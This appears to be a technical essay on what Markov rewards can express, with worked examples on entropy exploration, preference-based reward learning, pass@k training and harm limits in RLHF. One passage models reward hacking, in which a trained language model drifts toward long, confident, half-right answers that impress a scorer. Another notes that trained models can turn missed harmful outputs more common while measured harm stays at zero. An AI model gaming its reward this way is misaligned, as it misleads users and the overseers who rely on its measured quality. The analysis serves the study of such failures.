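The usual score for an even spread is entropy. Let $d(s)$ be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$, which is $(1-\gamma)$ times the occupancy measure added up over actions. The entropy is

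$$H(d)=-\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s),$$

which is highest when all shares are equal. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, by Hazan and colleagues (2019), is about finding policies that maximise it.

Suppose a robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability and at every step either stays or switches rooms. With $\gamma=0.9$, its four deterministic stationary policies give:

| Policy | Share of time in A | Entropy of the shares | Average entropy within one run |
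|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Head for A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Head for B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The first two policies take the same action in both rooms, and the last two take a different action in each room. Ranking the first two above the last two is therefore the "exclusive or" task again, which no Markov reward can express.

An agent can still pursue entropy with a reward that changes during training. Apart from a constant, the slope of $H$ with respect to $d(s)$ is $-\ln d(s)$, and using this as the reward gives the agent more for being in rooms it rarely visits. While it heads for A, it receives 0.05 per step in A and 3.0 per step in B, so its next policy will head for B. Once the shares are equal, both rooms give 0.69 and every policy is optimal for that reward. The reward that fits the goal then no longer distinguishes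 the right policy from the others, as with the parcel robot's penalty of 20.

To make an agent match a demonstrator, the designer can penalise the squared difference between their occupancy measures. Suppose the demonstrator spends 70% of the time in A. A fixed reward for being in A would make the robot spend 95% of its time there, whereas the squared difference is smallest when the robot also spends 70% of its time there. Even if the occupancy measures match perfectly, the behaviour can differ, as the coin-tossing robot and the memoryless robot from the first section show.

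A designer may also care about how random the robot's behavior is, for example because she wants it to be predictable. Subramani and colleagues consider an agent with two equally rewarded actions and a penalty on the entropy of its choice. The two deterministic policies tie, and every random policy ranks below them. No score on histories can express this ranking, because a random policy's expected score is an average of the two tied scores and therefore equals them. An event specification can express it by ranking policies according to the probability of their more likely action.

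Event specifications can express every objective defined on the occupancy measure if the designer is willing to use the long list of events from the previous section.

### Good coverage on average and in a single run

The last column of the table differs sharply from the one before it. A robot that always stays divides its time evenly between the rooms when we average over many runs, because half of them start in each room, but in any one run it visits only one room. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, by Mutti and colleagues (2022), studies this difference. As with rules for several returns, the designer can apply $f$ to the average over runs, which is the standard objective, or to each run separately. The two are the same when $f$ is linear, but when $f$ is concave, the average score of single runs is never higher than the score of the average and may be much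 lower.

A designer who collects training data over a thousand runs can pool it, so the average matters. But if the robot has one battery charge to search a building for a gas leak, only that run matters.

A stationary policy is always enough to achieve the best average coverage, but a robot may need memory to achieve the best coverage in a single run, as the guard with two gates to cover in two days did.

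### Behaviour in states the agent never visits

As the first section noted, no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state neither ever enters. In Proposition 3.9, Subramani and colleagues extend this to any list of returns, however the returns are compared. No event specification can separate the two policies either, since each event has the same probability under both. A designer who scores policies directly can separate them by giving one a score of 1 and the other 0.

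Such a preference can be reasonable. Suppose the agent is a robot and the unvisited state is a smoke-filled corridor it can't leave, where one policy would sound the alarm and the other would do nothing. The designer expects the robot never to enter the corridor, but someone might carry it in, or her model of the building might be wrong. So she would want the policy that sounds the alarm, even though both policies behave identically in every run her model allows.

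She can get it by changing the training environment. If 1% of runs start in the corridor, the two policies produce different histories. With a reward of 1 for each step in which the alarm sounds, their expected returns differ by $0.01/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.1 with $\gamma=0.9$. But she has to think of the corridor beforehand, and the extra runs slightly change how the expected returns of other policies compare.

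## What the limits mean for training AI systems

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Sutton's reward hypothesis is about goals. *Reward is enough* (2021), which he wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, makes a further claim about abilities. They wrote that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent" in its environment. Their example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually build a company.

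*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects mainly to the assumption that this reward is a single number. Both sides agree that the hypothesis assumes this, but they disagree about nearly everything that follows from the assumption.

Silver and colleagues hold that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises, and that no single number can represent lexicographic priorities. Suppose a robot can make 10 deliveries to ward 1, 10 to ward 2, or 4 to each. With any weights that add up to 1, the third option scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. But a single reward, given at the end of the day and equal to the smaller of the two wards' totals, favours the third option. This only requires the state to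 record the deliveries so far, just as risk-averse utilities require it to record a running total. Vamplew and colleagues' objection is stronger for rules that compare averages over many runs, because recording more in the state doesn't help there.

Silver and colleagues also treat problems with several objectives as special cases, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover them. Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, that a single reward is a special case of a vector of rewards. They are right mathematically, but an agent with several rewards also needs a rule for comparing them, and if that rule is a fixed weighted sum, the vector cannot express anything that a single reward cannot. Keeping the rewards separate can still help the agent learn. An agent that has estimated each return separately can change its behaviour almost at once when the weights change, while one that has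 seen only the total has to start learning again.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward is enough for acquiring knowledge, for imitation and for basic language. They think perception, social intelligence and the full use of human language involve conflicting aims, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. However, a single reward can make an agent balance conflicting aims. If the penalty is 20 for a mistake and 1 for a second look, and a second look lowers the probability of a mistake from 0.2 to 0.1, then looking again raises the expected return by 1. Their argument shows that trade-offs are common, but not that a single reward can't produce these abilities.

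The evidence from animals is also mixed. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and that the brain values food more when the animal is hungry. But a Markov reward can do the same if hunger is part of the state. They also accept that evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced all these drives, and that an artificial agent with one reward might develop several internal ones, but they consider it more practical to build them in. The disagreement is then about which design is better rather than whether a single reward could ever be enough.

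Their last argument is that maximising a single reward is dangerous even if it works. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all resources to make paperclips. In their alternative, the agent learns policies for many different trade-offs, an overseer selects one, and people review the results and adjust the trade-off or add an objective. This makes a bad trade-off easier to correct, but it doesn't supply an objective that nobody thought of. In one of their examples, software that trades electricity for a household might submit bluff bids. The software already has separate objectives for comfort and cost, but neither penalises market manipulation.

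### Expressing a goal, learning it and writing it down

The pebble collector would fail its designer because she wrote the wrong reward, which can happen even when a right one exists. The "exclusive or" task is different because no Markov reward on the original states can express it. An agent can also fail to learn from a reward that expresses the goal perfectly.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies such a case. A language model receives a starting point and a list of arrows that form two separate chains, and it has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. The reward depends only on the last token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes. This reward expresses the task whatever examples the model trains on, but the model learns to reason step by step only with the right examples. If the model fails, a designer should therefore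 check the training data before looking for a more expressive reward.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of a wrongly written reward. Let $q$ be the probability that a person would accept an answer, and $s$ a feature that impresses the scorer but has no value. The reward is

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s.$$

Training maximises $r$ but also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour $\pi_0$, with a weight $\lambda$ on this penalty. For a given prompt, the resulting policy chooses an answer $z$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\lambda}$. Suppose there are three possible answers and $\alpha = 0.5$:

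| Answer | Starting probability | $q$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and plain | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Half right, long and confident | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

In pairs of different answers drawn from the starting model, $r$ is higher for the better answer 88% of the time, so it looks like a good reward. People would accept 60% of the starting model's answers. Moderate training with $\lambda = 0.1$ raises this to about 75%, but with $\lambda = 0.02$ the model almost always gives the long, confident answer, and acceptance falls to 50%. One number per answer is enough here, and $r = q$ would be correct, so the form of the reward does not cause the failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls such failures reward hacking and lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical symptoms.

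### Learning a reward from human judgements

Designers often avoid writing a reward by hand. They show people pairs of runs, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. The usual assumption is that people add up a reward for each step and tend to prefer the higher total:

$$P(h \succ h') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat G(h)-\hat G(h'))}}, \qquad \hat G(h)=\sum_t \hat R(s_t,a_t).$$

Subramani and colleagues point out that anyone who uses a model that scores single transitions assumes that a Markov reward can express the task. Christiano and colleagues used such a model in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *SP3O* (2026) attributes the same assumption to most existing work on learning from preferences.

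If the judgements don't have this form, more of them won't help. Suppose people compare runs of the corridor robot and always prefer runs that keep to the same side in both corridors. Let $x$ be the reward for left minus the reward for right in corridor 1, and $y$ the same difference in corridor 2. To fit all four comparisons between a matching and a mismatching run, $x$, $-x$, $y$ and $-y$ would all have to be positive, which is impossible. The best fit is $x = y = 0$, so the model gives either run in every comparison a 50% chance of being preferred, however many comparisons it is trained on.

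Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, measured the loss on tasks where the past matters. In one of them, an agent moves around a plane and earns rewards in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key. The state contains only its position. The reward models had to predict the total for each run, and the researchers then compared their predictions for single steps with the true rewards. The table gives mean squared errors on new runs, averaged over ten repeats:

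| Reward model | Error in total | Error per step |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts the total directly | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, predicts each step | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Memory plus direct access to the latest step | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The model without memory had a root-mean-square error of about 2.8 on a run's total, compared with about 0.6 for the last model. The memory is a vector that a neural network updates after every step, so the last two models resemble reward machines whose update rule the network learns from data. Agents trained with the true rewards but without the memory did poorly, because they couldn't tell whether they had the key. Early and colleagues therefore added the learned memory to the agent's state, in addition to giving it the learned reward.

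In the hardest task, a simulated spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. Only agents trained with the last model learned to hover reliably. They did better than agents given the true rewards and memory, possibly because small errors in the learned reward happened to guide them.

The labels came from a program that knew the true reward, so the experiment shows what a model loses when judgements depend on the past, but not how often people's judgements do. The researchers also knew in advance that a memory of two numbers would be enough for each task. To imitate human error, they swapped some of the labels. On nearly every measure in the four navigation tasks, the best model did better than the model without memory did on clean labels until at least 30% of the best model's labels were swapped.

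An automaton can also supply the comparisons. *RLAF* (2025) uses one to generate preferences between parts of runs and fits a reward to those preferences. The proof that the learned policy is nearly optimal assumes that the reward model can express the task.

Another option is to train without a reward model. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) scores each run by the share of the agent's own recent runs that it beats, then divides this score equally among the run's steps. In one experiment, simulated robots had to collect as much reward as possible while collecting at most $r_{\max}$ in the last quarter of a run. A robot that collects reward at a steady rate can't exceed $4r_{\max}$ in total without breaking the limit. Robots trained with the new method consistently exceeded $4r_{\max}$ by collecting more early on, while those trained with a Markov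 reward model often struggled to. When the researchers flipped some of the comparisons at random, the new method did noticeably worse than the reward model in some environments, perhaps because fitting a model averages out such errors.

The same method can handle preferences that form a cycle, like those between the three taxi trips. A reward model has to rank the options, and in experiments that combined the preferences of three groups, the policy trained with a reward model typically settled on one option. With the new method, the agent learned almost exactly the mixture of options that no alternative beats on average. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that a single reward can't always represent annotators who disagree.

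A reward model can also be wrong when people do have a Markov reward in mind, because they may not judge short clips by the rewards in them. Suppose a robot earns its only reward at the office. One clip shows it approaching the office door and another shows it entering a dead end. Neither clip contains any reward, but most people would prefer the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) therefore assumes that people judge by regret, or how far the robot's choices fall short of the best available ones. In the paper's tests on artificial preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than a model based on the sum of rewards, even though each was trained on data that fitted its own assumption.

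Researchers who test a method for repairing wrong rewards have to distinguish failures of the method from errors in the model of human preferences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore uses simulated judgements of whole runs, because a poor result with judgements of short clips could come from either problem.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that when a reward is inferred from demonstrations, arbitrarily small errors in the model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the reward. But under a further assumption about the shape of human behaviour, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In the paper's experiments, better human models consistently led to better rewards.

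### When the state is the whole text

Many of the limits on Markov rewards do not apply to language models. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual formulation, in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, an action is the next token, and a single reward arrives at the end. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the environment is a tree, which is an exception to Skalse and Abate's theorem about risk.

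A designer can therefore reward any condition on the text without adding memory. For example, a Markov reward given at the last token can express "state the warning before the instructions", which depends on order; "use the same spelling throughout", which is another form of the "exclusive or" task; and "finish within 200 words", which is a deadline. A reward model that reads the whole response also doesn't have to assume that quality is a sum of scores for individual tokens.

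The limit that comes from averaging remains. Suppose users ask the model to flip a coin, and the designer wants heads half the time. As with the parcel robot's two routes, no reward makes an even mix of heads and tails the only optimum.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model changes this because, unlike an expected reward, it isn't linear in the probabilities of the responses. If the starting model outputs heads 90% of the time, a bonus of $\lambda\ln 9$ for tails makes an even split the unique optimum. But the designer has to know the 90% figure to set the bonus, and the objective is no longer just an expected reward.

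Having all the information in the text also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) tested models on a board task, giving some only the list of past moves and others the current board. The moves determine the board, so both groups had the same information in principle, but the models that saw the board consistently did better. Other models received every past board along with the moves. They relied mostly on the latest board, and their performance collapsed when the researchers removed it.

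When an agent acts through tools, the text is only part of the state, because it doesn't record files the agent never opened, changes other people made, or the effects of a command that printed nothing. Suppose an agent deletes a folder without listing its contents. The text is identical whether the folder was empty or held the only copy of someone's work. A program that inspects the disk can give the two cases different rewards, but no reward computed from the text can. The agent can't tell them apart either, so its best option is to list the files before deleting the folder. If the software also shortens old text to save space, the agent loses part of its history and may need the same kind of memory as a robot.

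*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the general problem of an agent that must infer hidden facts from its past observations. The full history would be enough, but it keeps growing. The paper's algorithm learns what to remember by maximising reward directly, and it did better in experiments than methods that learn what to remember by predicting future observations.

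Designers also combine several scores for one response. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on answer quality plus 0.25 times a score for finding useful documents, where both scores lie between 0 and 1. A perfect answer therefore always scores higher than a worthless one. But an answer of quality 0.5 with perfect retrieval scores 0.75, which is more than the 0.7 given to an answer of quality 0.7 with no useful retrieval. A smaller weight on retrieval would cause fewer of these reversals.

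The weight on the retrieval score matters less when all the attempts at a question have the same answer quality. Algorithms such as GRPO subtract the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If only the retrieval scores differ, the factor of 0.25 cancels, and those scores alone determine which attempts the model learns from. The agent can therefore learn from questions it always gets wrong, which it could not do if the reward measured only answer quality.

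### Success in at least one of k attempts

When a computer can check answers, as it often can for code or formal proofs, a user may let the model try $k$ times and keep any attempt that works. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Consider three models and two problems that are equally common:

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average, one attempt | Average, two attempts |
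|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in problem 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Specialist in problem 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

No reward for single attempts can rank the generalist above both specialists. On each problem, the generalist behaves like an even mixture of the two, so its expected reward is the average of theirs.

The difficulty disappears if a run consists of both attempts. The designer gives a reward of 1 at the end if at least one attempt is correct, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability that at least one attempt is correct, which is 0.5 for the specialists and 0.75 for the generalist.

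When the attempts are treated as one run, it also matters whether the second can depend on the first. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers and the model has no idea which is right. If the attempts are independent, the model does best to choose at random each time, and at least one attempt is right with probability 0.75. If it can see its first answer, it can give the other one next and always succeed. It can't do this when the attempts run in parallel, so it has to randomize instead of relying on memory, like the guard with two gates to cover.

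A model can learn this objective from parallel attempts by giving problems different weights. The derivative of the success probability with respect to $p$ is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With $k = 8$, the weight is about 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and less than one millionth for a problem it solves 90% of the time. Training on single attempts gives both problems a weight of 1. The weights for $k = 8$ change as the model improves, so a fixed reward for each attempt can't reproduce them.

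To estimate the objective, one can sample $n \ge k$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ attempts would include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one correct attempt out of four and $k = 2$, this gives 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 0.25 into the earlier formula gives 0.44, and this method underestimates on average because the formula is curved. If all the attempts fail, neither calculation provides a training signal, so the model has to succeed occasionally to learn from the objective, even when the objective expresses the goal.

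Training for several attempts can make a model worse for users who get only one. A model that solves each of the two problems 45% of the time succeeds within two attempts with probability about 0.70, compared with 0.5 for the specialists, but it does worse than they do on a single attempt. Extra attempts also help little if nobody can tell which answer is right. A user who picks one of the model's two answers at random does no better than with a single attempt.

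### Helpfulness with a limit on harm

The same arithmetic applies to harmful responses. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in a thousand attempts, someone who asks a thousand times has a 0.63 probability of getting at least one. A designer who wants to limit harm therefore has to decide what the limit applies to, such as a single response or all of a user's attempts.

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, fits one model to judgements of helpfulness and another to judgements of harm. It then maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score within a limit, which it enforces by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training. This is a constrained decision process like the one discussed earlier, with responses in place of deliveries.

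An average harm score can hide serious failures. Suppose safe responses score below 0, harmful ones score above 0, and the average must not exceed 0. If 90% of responses score −1 and 10% score 8, the average is −0.1, which meets the limit although one response in ten is harmful. Scoring every harmful response 1 and every other response 0 prevents this, because the average is then the probability of harm.

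Even a limit on that probability may allow harm to concentrate on a few requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is about making poisons. Model X gives a harmful answer to every such request and to no others, while model Y gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand requests of every kind.

| Limit | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm at most 0.001, averaged over requests | Met | Met |
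| Probability of harm at most 0.001 for each request | Broken | Met |
| No harmful response at all | Broken | Broken |

The penalty for moving away from the starting model gives each value of the multiplier exactly one best policy, which changes gradually as the multiplier rises. This avoids the problem with the parcel robot, which kept switching between its two routes.

Suppose harmful and harmless answers are equally helpful, and the starting model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time. Subtracting $\lambda\ln 11$, or about $2.4\lambda$, from the reward for harmful answers divides the odds of harm by 11, which lowers the probability to exactly 1%. But the same penalty applies to every request. On a request where the starting model is harmful half the time, the probability falls only to about 8%. Setting a limit for each request would generally require a different penalty for each one.

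A ban on any harmful response is a condition on the text, so the designer can penalise every violation. With this training method, a finite penalty still leaves some probability of harm. A penalty of $10\lambda$ divides the odds of harm by about 22,000, which would reduce a starting probability of 10% to about one in 200,000.

All these calculations assume that the harm model is right. Suppose 10% of the starting model's responses are harmful and the harm model misses one in twenty of them. If training removes all the harmful responses that the harm model detects and leaves the relative proportions of the others unchanged, the measured rate falls to zero, but about 0.55% of responses are still harmful. If the helpfulness model scores the missed ones highly, further training will make them more common while the measured rate stays at zero.
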